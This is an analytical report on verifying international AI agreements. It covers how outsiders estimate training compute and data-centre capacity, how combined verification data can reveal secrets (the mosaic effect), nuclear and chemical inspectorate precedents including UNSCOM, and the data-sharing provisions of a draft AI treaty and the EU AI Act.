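Prices give a rougher indication. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5, compared with $5 for the earlier GPT-4o. Lockwood (*GPT 4.5*) thinks the difference probably reflects the model's size. He also quotes an OpenAI engineer who said in an interview that no single cluster had enough compute for the training run. Neither fact is enough to calculate the model's size or training compute, and the price also includes the seller's profit margin.

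### Whether GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Each numbered GPT model before GPT-5 used about 100 times the training compute of the one before it. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (September 2025), Epoch AI argued that GPT-5 had probably broken this pattern. The argument depends on the distinction between pre-training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text, and post-training, in which the developer improves the model's answers with more specialised training.

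Epoch AI guessed that OpenAI spent about $200 million on computing for GPT-4.5's pre-training. Developers at that time typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, which gives $2 million for post-training. Epoch AI thought xAI's Grok 4 had cost around $500 million to train and expected GPT-4.5's cost to be "slightly lower", although its estimate for GPT-4.5 was less than half as large.

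From about September 2024, laboratories learned to use post-training to produce "reasoning models", and Epoch AI estimates that this gave the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. A model as good as GPT-4.5 would then cost about $22 million to train ($20 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training) instead of $202 million.

GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at many tasks, so OpenAI presumably spent more than $2 million on post-training it. To match GPT-4.5's total, OpenAI would have had to spend about $182 million, some 90 times as much. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI did not have time for this. Post-training on that scale needs many experiments and specially prepared data, and OpenAI was under pressure because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding.

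The claim about time is the weak point. Epoch AI also mentions an estimate that post-training compute can grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, a 90-fold increase would take about eight months, less than the roughly eleven months between the appearance of the new techniques and the release of GPT-5. The cost figures are therefore inconclusive without the further judgement that experiments and data held OpenAI back.

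Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but it is uncertain about the exact numbers and describes the tenfold saving as a rough figure based on limited data. If experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5, because press reports suggest that OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI does not appear to have published the compute used for either model, so nobody outside the company can check the result.

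Even if the comparison is right, it only ranks two models, and a verifier could not use it to determine whether GPT-5 used more than 10²⁶ operations. It also shows a limit of estimating compute from test scores, since a curve fitted to older models would have overestimated GPT-5's compute.

### Reading a data centre from above

Data centres are easier to study because they are large and stand in the open. *Methodology* describes how Epoch AI's analysts searched satellite images of Madison County, Mississippi, for freshly cleared land after *The New York Times* drew their attention to Amazon data centres in the state. They matched the buildings there to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Free, frequent, low-resolution images show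 roughly when land was cleared and roofs were finished. Sharper images, with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, show the individual fans on the cooling units.

The analysts count the fans because the cooling equipment has to remove the heat that the computers produce. Using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, they estimated how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. Then

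IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead,

where IT power is the electrical capacity that the computing hardware needs, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The site's total power is higher, typically by 20% to 40%.

Permits and company statements provide separate estimates. Backup generators burn diesel and pollute the air, so an American operator normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application lists the generators and their capacity. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's total power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Because the six sources estimate the same quantity and mostly confirm one another, the sixth added little to the first five.

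Estimating computing capacity from power is harder, because chips differ greatly in how much they compute per watt. In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images reveal little about the number or type of chips in a building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by an author who had worked on Epoch AI's project, acknowledges that images cannot show the chips but argues that the images support broad estimates of capacity. When Epoch AI has no direct information about a site's chips, it infers them from estimates of what the owner bought about three months earlier.

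Much depends on this inference. For example, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records a revision on 6 November 2026 for a Huawei data centre in Wuhu, China.

| Wuhu data centre | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 199 MW | 197 MW |
| Huawei Ascend 910C chips | 100,700 | 22,800 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B chips | 0 | 33,300 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR chips | 0 | 33,100 |
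| Nvidia H20 chips | 0 | 83,600 |
| Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | 97,000 | 53,000 |

The power estimate hardly changed, but the estimate of computing capacity fell by 45%. As in the earlier calculation from a meter reading, the missing fact is the type of chip, which shipment records or chip attestation would supply.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on 6 November, ranks the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power. Colossus 2, xAI's second data centre in Memphis, is second with about 946, and Abilene is third with about 824. Colossus 2 was ahead of New Carlisle until 19 October, when Epoch AI raised its figure for the Indiana site from 910, and it still leads in computing capacity. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true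 value, so New Carlisle's 10% lead is well within the margin of error.

### Estimates compared with later figures

Epoch AI has been able to check two of its cooling capacity estimates against official figures, and both were nearly exact. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, its analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts. A permit gives the towers' water flow, which converts to about 212 megawatts. In other cases, the cooling model's results were between 77% and 118% of a reference value that was itself an estimate, based for example on the number of chips. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit this reference data, which partly explains the agreement.

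Colossus 2 offers a more public test because SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, had to describe the site to investors before selling shares. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* notes 121 chillers in a satellite image of 8 September 2025, enough for about 200 megawatts. SpaceX later stated that the first cluster had about 110,000 chips and 210 megawatts of "compute power", which is within 5% of that estimate. However, Epoch AI takes "compute power" to exclude some equipment and puts the cluster's IT power at 239 megawatts, which widens the gap to 16%. Epoch AI has also revised its timeline since the filing, so it is not certain that its analysts settled on 200 megawatts before seeing SpaceX's figure.

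The images were more useful in a dispute with Musk. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, he presented the site in January 2026 as running at a gigawatt, and Epoch AI replied that it had about 350 megawatts of cooling. SpaceX's figures fit the lower number, since the first two clusters total 430 megawatts and Epoch AI dates the second to April. The glossary in SpaceX's amended filing, the *S-1/A*, defines "gigawatt-scale" by what a facility is designed to handle, which may explain some of the difference.

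The 946 megawatts in the ranking is based on SpaceX's own figures, so it is not an independent check on the company. Those figures, for three phases of construction, add up to about 830 megawatts, and multiplying by 1.14, Epoch AI's standard allowance for other computing equipment, gives 946. An estimate based on the cooling equipment alone was about 850 megawatts, roughly 10% less.

Other analysts approached Colossus 2 through its electricity supply. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* used figures from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a listed company that rents out gas turbines. xAI accounted for 67% of Solaris' 1,700-megawatt order book, or 1,140 megawatts. About 240 of these were at Colossus 1, which left 900 for a new joint venture between xAI and Solaris. In mid-May 2026, Cleanview estimated from satellite images that about 59 turbines supplied Colossus 2, with a capacity of 1,300 megawatts.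 If total power is 1.4 times IT power, that would support about 930 megawatts of computing hardware. Solaris had disclosed its order book for its own investors, but others could use it to learn the scale of xAI's plans.

Outsiders can apparently measure what a company has built much better than they can predict when it will finish. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that Colossus 2 would reach 1 gigawatt of total power in February 2026 and that Abilene would in July. By Epoch AI's later figures, Colossus 2 passed 1 gigawatt between April and June. Abilene had only 618 megawatts of IT power in late October, or perhaps 870 megawatts of total power.

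### Counting the staff

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wanted to know how many researchers a treaty would have to monitor. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they added up the names that six developers had credited in their announcements and technical reports. OpenAI listed 470 contributors to GPT-5, Google 1,135 to Gemini 1.5, and Meta 559 to Llama 3. The Chinese developers listed fewer, with 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Qwen3 and 168 for Kimi K2, which brings the total to 2,708. Anthropic and xAI publish too little to count, and other companies may also have skilled staff, so the team estimated that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff.

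The first number is a count, but almost half of the second is a judgement about companies that have no contributor list. The six lists also measure different things and come from different years, and some contributors may have worked on a model only briefly or left since. None of the companies appears to have published a total that could be used to check the estimate. The estimate is good enough to show that a treaty body could keep track of a large share of top researchers, which was its purpose, and it probably would be even if the true figure were 3,000 or 8,000.

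A staffing declaration would give analysts a more accurate headcount. Combined with the public list of people credited on a model, which is harmless by itself, it would also let them estimate how many staff work on other projects. Suppose a laboratory declares 800 technical staff and credits 500 people on its latest model (both figures are invented). Up to 300 people are then working on something else, perhaps products, safety or an unannounced model. If the declaration also divides staff by type of work, a rival could tell which.

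### How much verification data would add

If outsiders can already work out a secret from open sources, a verification measure reveals little more about it. The clearest example is the capacity of a large American data centre. At Colossus 2, an estimate from images of the cooling equipment came within about 10% of the figure based on the company's own numbers, and a government with better satellites and its own informants would probably do at least as well. The mosaic effect would therefore be a weak reason for a company to refuse to register such a site.

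But capacity is only part of what a verifier would collect. Epoch AI notes that data centres typically consume 60% to 80% of their capacity on average. Unlike a meter, a satellite image does not show how consumption varies from day to day. Epoch AI often does not know which company uses a site, or how much of it. It also estimates that it covers only about 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 78%, whereas a complete register would cover all of it.

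In several other cases, outsiders lacked one fact they needed. Epoch AI first put Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of its size, because it had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Outsiders also lack the hourly price they need to work out how many chips Anthropic rents at Colossus 2. SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month for computing. The newsletter Robonomics, in *SpaceX*, assumed that this covers all of the roughly 230,000 chips at Colossus 1 and estimated that Anthropic also rents 95,000 at Colossus 2, at an average of about $5 per chip-hour. At $4, the same payments would cover about 200,000 chips at Colossus 2.

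The reference agreement would supply one such missing fact, the dates of a large run. In the hypothetical run on 100,000 H100s, a declaration that the run lasted 60 days would narrow the compute estimate from 1.5–7.7 × 10²⁶ operations to 3.1–5.1 × 10²⁶. Analysts could not estimate compute from the dates alone, and the number of chips was already public.

Combining a harmless figure with other data can also mislead outsiders, who may not know what the figure includes. SpaceX deleted the cost of building the first two clusters at Colossus 2, $2.7 million per megawatt, from a draft of its IPO filing, but the financial data company PitchBook saw the draft. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* combined that cost with Anthropic's monthly payment and concluded that SpaceX could recover its spending on AI infrastructure in under a month. The arithmetic is right, since 430 megawatts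 at that price cost about $1.2 billion, but the price probably leaves out the chips. Epoch AI estimates that construction without computing equipment costs about $12 million per megawatt, and that the two clusters with chips cost $18.6 billion. Anthropic's payments, which also cover Colossus 1, would take about 15 months to reach that amount.

On this evidence, verification data would add little to what is known about the location and size of large American data centres. They would add much more about the compute used to train a particular model, the chips inside a building and how a laboratory uses them. These examples cannot show how often a single disclosure would supply the last missing fact, because analysts mostly write about the gaps they have noticed.

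The amount of public information also varies by country. American local governments often publish building and air-quality permits, but Epoch AI finds that permits can be harder to obtain elsewhere. A shipment register would therefore probably reveal more about a Chinese site such as Wuhu than about one in Texas, even if both countries supplied identical records. New laws could also make more information public. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Information is Power* (2026) reports that estimates of the energy a language model uses per query range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours because primary data are lacking. It proposes that Congress require data centres to report their electricity use separately for training and inference. If Congress did so, a rival would learn less from a verifier's meters, but anyone who already had the chip records could use the published figures to estimate how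 much computing a site devotes to training.

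## Inspectorates and draft AI treaties that pool their data

Inspectorates compare data from several sources because a false declaration is hard to keep consistent with all of them. A state that misreports one number would have to adjust every other number that depends on it, including those it does not control. But these comparisons may also reveal information that an honest state is entitled to keep secret.

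The problem is easiest to see at a plant that enriches uranium, which raises the share of the isotope needed for reactors and bombs by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Suppose a state declares that over a year the plant took in F = 9,968 kg of natural uranium (0.711% of that isotope), produced P = 1,000 kg enriched to 3.5%, and left T = 8,968 kg of waste at 0.4%. (These figures are invented.) Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units:

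work = P × V(0.035) + T × V(0.004) − F × V(0.00711), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)).

The result is about 3,600 units. If inspectors counted 4,000 centrifuges, each did an average of about 0.9 units of work in the year. If they have reason to think that this type of machine can do 1.3, the plant could have done 5,200 units, and some of the missing 1,600 may have gone into undeclared uranium. If the state declared everything, however, the inspectors have learned how good its centrifuges are. They could not have learned this from the uranium accounts or the machine count alone, but they have to combine the two to look for missing work.

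### How the nuclear inspectorate combines and protects data

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. For decades it concentrated on the material that states declared. Then Iraq turned out to have run a secret weapons programme despite having a full inspection agreement, and the IAEA concluded that it must also look for undeclared material and activities. In 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access in states that accept it.

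The agency now evaluates each state as a whole, using three kinds of information. The state reports on its nuclear material and the design of its plants. Inspectors add measurements, samples and camera footage. The rest comes from other sources, including satellite images, trade data, scientific publications and intelligence from other governments. Scher and colleagues, who proposed the US-Chinese coalition described earlier, note that such intelligence helped the agency investigate undeclared enrichment in Iran and led it to demand a special inspection in North Korea. They also quote an IAEA description of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, which together collect over a million pieces of encrypted data.

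The rules on secrecy are older than this system. They come from the IAEA's model text for inspection agreements, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 5 requires the agency to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" and other confidential information. The agency may not pass anything it learns to any state, organisation or person, with two exceptions. It may give specific information to its Board of Governors, which consists of member states, and to staff who need it for their duties, but only as far as the work requires. It may also publish summaries if the board decides to and the states concerned agree. Article 5 of the IAEA's agreement with Iran contains the same duty.

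Other paragraphs limit what the agency collects. It may ask only for the minimum information it needs. If a state considers a plant's design particularly sensitive, inspectors must be prepared to study the drawings on the state's premises and leave them there. A state can also object to a particular inspector, and the agency must then propose someone else. These limits make a mosaic harder to assemble, since an analyst in Vienna cannot easily compare a satellite image with a drawing kept in another country.

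Paragraph 5 works less well against inference. It restricts who receives information, and employees inside the agency may receive only what they need for their jobs. An analyst who evaluates a whole state must combine everything, so she needs all of it. The rule does not prevent her from working out how good the centrifuges are, only from telling another government.

The model text also shows how hard it is to disclose a total without disclosing anything else. A state may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a non-explosive military use, such as fuelling submarines. Under paragraph 14, the arrangement must not give the agency classified knowledge of the military activity, but the state must report the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material. Anyone who knew that total and could count the submarines in harbour could make a fair estimate of the fuel in each reactor.

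National rules tend to protect one document at a time. In the United States, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulation requires a plant operator who wants special protection for information going to the IAEA to identify the document, or the part of it, and explain the reasons in full. An operator whose documents are sensitive only when read together would find it difficult to complete such a request.

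The agency has had leaks. In 2012 it acknowledged that hackers had taken experts' contact details from an old server. In May 2025 its director general reported that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. The leaks that matter most for the mosaic effect are of its restricted reports on Iran, which regularly reach journalists soon after the agency sends them to board members. The reports gave the amount of uranium fed into Iran's plants, the enriched output and the number of machines. Analysts in Washington used these figures to calculate the average performance of Iran's centrifuges, much as in the example above, although the agency had written the reports to assess compliance and not to describe the quality of the machines.

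### Chemical weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and requires states to declare plants that handle certain chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, in The Hague, carries out the inspections. The convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* has four parts, which cover handling information, staff conduct, protecting sensitive sites during inspections, and dealing with breaches.

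Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, information is confidential if the state that supplied it designates it so, or if the director general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) judges that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage that state or the working of the convention. Inspectors must collect only the information they need and use the least intrusive methods that are still effective. Unlike the IAEA, the OPCW routinely gives every member state the declarations of the others, so each member can make its own comparisons.

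One rule addresses combination indirectly. As far as effective verification allows, staff must store information in a form that does not directly identify the plant it came from, so anyone who stole a file of production figures would have to work out which plant the figures described. This protection is weak when the data identify the plant by themselves, as a chemical's name does if only one factory in a small country makes that chemical.

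The annex does not appear to have a rule on compiled data like the one in the American executive order on classification. The director general could probably apply his damage test to a compiled file, since its wording does not limit it to single items. But a state that designates its own documents cannot see what the organisation holds from other sources, so it cannot tell which of its harmless documents have become sensitive when combined with that data.

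### The dispute over UNSCOM

Rules like these depend on the verifier not sharing its data. The best-known case in which a verifier may have shared its data is that of the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which searched Iraq for banned weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. UNSCOM relied on governments for staff, equipment and intelligence, and more than 40 countries were assisting it by early 1999, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999).

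*UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, in Arms Control Today, reports that American officials confirmed they had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept coded radio messages between its security services. The officials said they had done this only in cooperation with UNSCOM, to discover how Iraq was hiding its weapons. Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, report that officials also acknowledged receiving intelligence about Iraq from the inspectors and called it a by-product of the inspectors' mission.

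The people involved disagreed about who controlled the interception. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, said that UN inspectors ran and controlled it. Scott Ritter, who led the team working against Iraqi concealment, agreed about the early years. But he said in an interview on Global Policy Forum's website that the United States took over the operation in March 1998 with the approval of Ekeus's successor, Richard Butler. Ritter also said that his team had learned a great deal about the security of Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein. Whenever the information concerned Saddam's personal safety, Ritter said, "we would dump it", though Iraq could not have checked whether they did.

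Other claims remained allegations. On 6 January 1999 Gellman (1999) reported in *The Washington Post*, citing unnamed confidants of the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, that Annan had evidence he considered convincing that the inspectors had helped to collect intelligence for American efforts to undermine the Iraqi government. The American government denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam, and Butler denied that his team had spied. One of Annan's senior aides said that the Secretary-General did not supervise UNSCOM and therefore had no knowledge of the alleged activities, according to the *Christian Science Monitor*'s "Did US use the UN in bid to topple Saddam?" *Time* reported that American officials thought Annan's staff had leaked the story to discredit Butler.

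A more serious allegation followed on 2 March. Citing American government employees and documents, Gellman (1999) reported that US intelligence had for three years placed agents and equipment in the inspection teams to listen to the Iraqi military, without telling UNSCOM. The White House and the State Department declined to comment directly. Annan, Butler and Ekeus all denied knowing of such an operation, but this does little to settle the matter, since UNSCOM was allegedly not told.

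Even the version that American officials accepted is awkward for a verifier, because although the inspectors had a legitimate reason to intercept the radio traffic, a government hostile to Iraq helped interpret it. Whether or not the worst of the reports were true, they did lasting damage, and Arms Control Today judged that they might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility. Iraq refused to let UNSCOM return after the American and British bombing of December 1998. A year later the Security Council created a replacement, UNMOVIC, with China, France and Russia abstaining, as the Washington Institute records.

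### Why access that reassures can also endanger

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that Iraq, which proved to have no stockpile of forbidden weapons, obstructed inspectors because it feared what else they would see. The Special Security Organisation both hid the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam, and the presidential palaces where he lived were large enough to conceal weapons work. Any inspection thorough enough to prove that the programmes had ended would therefore have shown Washington, which was supporting attempts to remove Saddam, how he protected himself.

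In Coe and Vaynman's general theory of arms control, a state will accept a deal only if monitoring makes the other side's arming visible enough, which they call the transparency requirement. The monitored state will accept only if the information does not give the other side too great an advantage, which they call the security requirement. If no level of access satisfies both, there is no deal, even though both states would save money by making one.

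Their model has two states bargaining over something worth 1 in each period. In each period, one state may try to arm in secret, at cost k, and succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, monitoring catches it with probability τ. Next period counts for δ times as much as this one. S is the value that the deal saves by avoiding conflict, and G is what the arming state would gain by acquiring the weapons rather than being caught and punished. The state has no reason to cheat in secret if

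δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The left side is the reward it would lose, multiplied by the chance that the other side finds out, and the right side is the expected benefit of trying. With invented values of δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, k = 0.2, S = 2 and G = 10, τ has to be at least 0.33, so the verifier needs only about a one-in-three chance of catching an attempt in each period.

That calculation ignores what else monitoring reveals. Let W be the value that the monitoring state could expect if it broke the deal and started a conflict with everything it had learned. Let N be the arming state's value once it has the new weapons, and V its value with no deal. The deal can hold only if

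1 + δW − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

The combined value of the two sides' best ways of breaking the deal must not exceed the total there is to share. With N = 16 and V = 6, that total is 20 and W can be at most about 13.2. If the monitoring state could have expected 12 before it had any access, all the side benefits of its access can be worth at most about 1.2.

Coe and Vaynman say little directly about the mosaic effect, because they describe openness with a single number and do not model how separate measures combine. But the limit on W applies to everything the monitoring state has learned, taken together. Negotiators can approach that limit one measure at a time if the benefits of each measure add up, but if two measures reveal much more together than separately, a measure that seems acceptable by itself could break the deal.

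Their evidence comes from three periods and includes arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. On Iraq, they draw on recordings of Saddam and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest demand would endanger the regime. Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed were at palaces or sites connected with the security organisation. The research they rely on found no evidence that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons, which had been the common explanation, and a good deal of evidence against it.

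Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could follow a battleship under construction for years, so the naval treaties needed no inspections. Limits on aircraft would have required inspectors in factories, since a civilian plant could quickly switch to making bombers. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how little war material it had in stock. A minister called this the "bareness of the cupboard", and the cabinet worried that if France learned of the shortage, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

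The trade-off eased in one Cold War case. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then decided it could not accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would have seen too much. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower access, and both sides accepted that some cheating might escape notice. American negotiators devised a sensor for one Soviet missile factory to detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Researchers later developed a related approach, information barriers, for warheads.

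This evidence shows what governments feared more clearly than whether they were right. The British cabinet papers record a worry about inspections that never took place, while Iraq's fears are better supported because inspectors did go there. Most of these cases also concern secrets that a single visit could expose, which Coe and Vaynman call "colocated" with the thing being limited. A mosaic is harder for a government to anticipate because no single place contains the secret.

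Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral third party could in principle avoid the trade-off by announcing only whether a state is complying. They add that both sides would have to trust it to report cheating and to keep out spies, and they cite UNSCOM, which an adversary reportedly infiltrated.

### Article X of the draft AI agreement

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would create a Coalition Technical Body to administer the rules, under an Executive Council initially made up of the United States and China. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions. The draft is stricter than the reference agreement used so far, since it would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor any run above 10²² FLOP. The technical body's Information Consolidation division would receive declarations, coordinate monitoring and take in any intelligence the parties chose to share.

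| Article | What the technical body would or could receive |
|---|---|
| IV | For each monitored training run, the code, the training data, an estimate of the compute and, on request, saved copies of the model |
| V | A register of every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, updated at least every 90 days, with locations, chip types, quantities, serial numbers and connections, plus 14 days' notice of each planned chip transfer |
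| VII | Readings of power, heat and network traffic, camera footage, operators' declarations of what their chips ran, and the results of re-running that work |
| IX | Interviews with researchers, records of their employment and reports from auditors placed inside organisations |
| X | Reports from whistleblowers, results of challenge inspections and states' own intelligence |

The technical body would choose among the methods in Articles VII and IX. If it used most of them, it would hold nearly every kind of data discussed so far about every large AI site in the member states. It could also supply each missing fact. To interpret a meter reading, for example, it could look up the chip type in the register and re-run the declared work under Article VII.

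The draft imposes several duties of secrecy. Article X requires the Information Consolidation division to take precautions to protect commercial, industrial, security and state secrets. During a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, inspectors must take "absolute care" with sensitive information and pass on only what is pertinent to the agreement. Under Article IX, reports on researchers must keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible. Inspectors may not take storage devices or data away from a training site. The technical body would see training data only under supervision, and a log would record who looked at what.

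Paragraph 4 of Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, including declarations, monitoring data, inspection results and registers. The technical body "does not filter or withhold information" from either country. By contrast, paragraph 5 of the IAEA's model text bars the inspectorate from passing such information to any state.

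The two sets of duties are compatible if secrecy means secrecy from everyone except the US and Chinese governments. That reading would protect a Chinese laboratory from a Japanese competitor or a journalist, but not from the US government, which is probably the observer it worries about most. Other member states would be worse placed. France, for example, would send its register to the technical body, which would have to forward it to both powers, but France would have no matching right to see theirs. The Executive Council may, but need not, share sensitive information with selected members that take part in its discussions.

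On another reading, the draft protects secrets before they reach the technical body. Inspectors leave out what is not pertinent, code stays on the site, and more sensitive facilities get automated monitoring with less access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues add in a footnote that methods should be narrow where possible, so that the technical body does not gain access to military secrets or users' data. But the inspector who decides what is pertinent sees only her own site. She cannot know what a cooling fault or a change of shift pattern would reveal to someone who also had the register, the power readings and the interviews. The agencies in the American secrecy cases made the same point about judges.

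Suppose two successive registers show that a Chinese site has grown from 40,000 to 90,000 chips, and employment records show that 60 specialists in one kind of training have moved to the nearest city. Both facts are collected to verify compliance, but an American analyst with both would know where China was concentrating its permitted AI work and roughly what kind of work it was. The register would also have a military use. Scher and colleagues want chips gathered into declared facilities partly because such facilities are easier to watch and, if a state breaks the agreement, to disable. A list of those facilities is therefore also a list of targets, and Coe and Vaynman expect this kind of exposure to prevent deals.

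Scher and colleagues would send all the data to both sides because they expect that neither power would accept a finding it could not check, and that each would want to base verification on its own analysis. If the technical body could hold back data, a state might suspect it of hiding evidence of cheating. Sharing everything removes that suspicion, and each power has some reason to behave well because it is exposed to the other. But it gives up the main benefit of a neutral inspectorate, which can compare the data without handing them to an adversary. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information through verification among the drawbacks of their proposal, but consider them worth accepting because they think uncontrolled AI development could lead to human extinction. A government that thought the danger smaller would probably want the technical body to filter the data before sharing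 them.

### What the European Union gathers

The EU's AI Act is already law, and it makes developers of general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, keep technical documentation. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 contains a Model Documentation Form that puts the required information in one place. The developer fills it in and keeps it up to date. Its fields include:

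- the model's architecture and main design choices
- its total number of parameters
- how long training took, in calendar days and in chip-days
- the training compute in FLOP
- the energy used for training, and the compute needed for a standard amount of use

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can ask for a model's number of parameters and compute to two significant figures. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office, and would get only a range or an order of magnitude for the same items. Companies that build products on the model receive a shorter selection without having to ask, mainly what they need to use the model properly.

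The difference in precision matters when someone combines the fields. Suppose a form gives 90 days of training, 900,000 chip-days on Nvidia H100s and 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (all invented). Dividing the chip-days by the days gives 10,000 chips. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so 900,000 chip-days could have produced at most 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer therefore achieved about 40% utilisation. The form has no field for utilisation, which indicates how good the developer's engineers are. A national official who knew only that training took one to three months and used on the order of 10²⁵ FLOP could not do the calculation.

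Article 78 of the Act imposes a duty of confidentiality on the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act, covering trade secrets, source code and national security. Authorities may request only data that are strictly necessary for their tasks, and must secure what they hold and delete it once they no longer need it. Where necessary, they may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement with those regulators guarantees adequate protection.

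The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce the duties on developers of general-purpose models. Under Article 91 it can demand the documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance, but it must state the legal basis and purpose of each request. A developer that refuses or supplies false information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

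The necessity test applies to each request separately. An official might have a good reason to ask for the compute in March, the energy use in June and the chip-days in September. The AI Office would then have the figures for the calculation above without ever having asked for the utilisation. The only part of Article 78 that would interrupt this is the duty to delete data, and only if officials decided in time, for example in May, that they no longer needed the March figure.

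## Whether rankings of single measures mislead

Proposals for verifying AI agreements usually list possible measures, often ranked by merit. Negotiators need the ranking because they can't bargain over dozens of measures at once. But the researchers who draw up these lists assess each measure separately, so a measure's rank may be a poor guide to what it would reveal when combined with the others.

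### What the published lists put in order

None of the main published lists ranks measures only by how much each exposes when used alone. Exposure is usually one of several considerations, and some lists leave it out.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking that nobody is doing forbidden AI research: eight for finding secret projects, twelve for watching organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking what declared chips are doing, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher sorts each group by priority, an informal judgement that weighs benefits against costs, including loss of privacy. He gives no separate figure for privacy, so a reader cannot tell whether a mechanism ranks low because it exposes too much or because it would not work well. Automated review of a developer's code ranks first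 among the twelve for declared organisations. Code is one of a laboratory's most sensitive possessions, but an automated reviewer might report only the violations it finds.

Some of Scher's entries already combine several kinds of data. To look for forbidden experiments on declared chips, for example, software would examine power draw, memory use and the user's organisation together. Another researcher could split this entry into three, and each would look less revealing than the original. How revealing a "single measure" appears therefore depends partly on how many kinds of data are grouped into one entry.

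In their catalogue, Wasil and colleagues group ten methods by whose permission each one needs, and comment on intrusiveness along the way. They describe data-centre inspections as invasive and warn that inspecting AI developers may put the developers' algorithms at risk. For energy monitoring and customs data, the only drawbacks they list concern detection. An operator might disguise its power use, for instance, and a country that makes its own chips would leave few customs records. They also match each method with others that make up for its weaknesses. They pair energy monitoring with customs data, because import records could show whether computing equipment had gone to an area with suspicious power consumption. The pairing makes sense because the two sources are more informative together, but for the same reason it may expose more than either source does alone, which they do not consider.

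In the more recent *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate ten ways of enforcing American export controls separately for maturity, effectiveness and the access required. They think these methods could also help to monitor future AI agreements. Only on-site inspection is rated simply "Invasive", and five methods are rated "Not Invasive". One of the five is a check of export documents, in which an auditor uses contracts, shipping papers and warehouse records to trace a random sample of chips from the manufacturer to the final facility.

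Avellar and Grunewald recommend layering the methods. Chips would continuously prove their location, occasional video inspections would back this up, and inspectors would visit when something looked wrong. The combined methods have no overall access rating, only individual ones. The two also suggest an online platform where companies would upload documents for automatic review. Before an inspection, these would include serial numbers, shipping logs and a map of the racks. The platform would be efficient, but it would put everything an analyst needed for a combined inference in one place.

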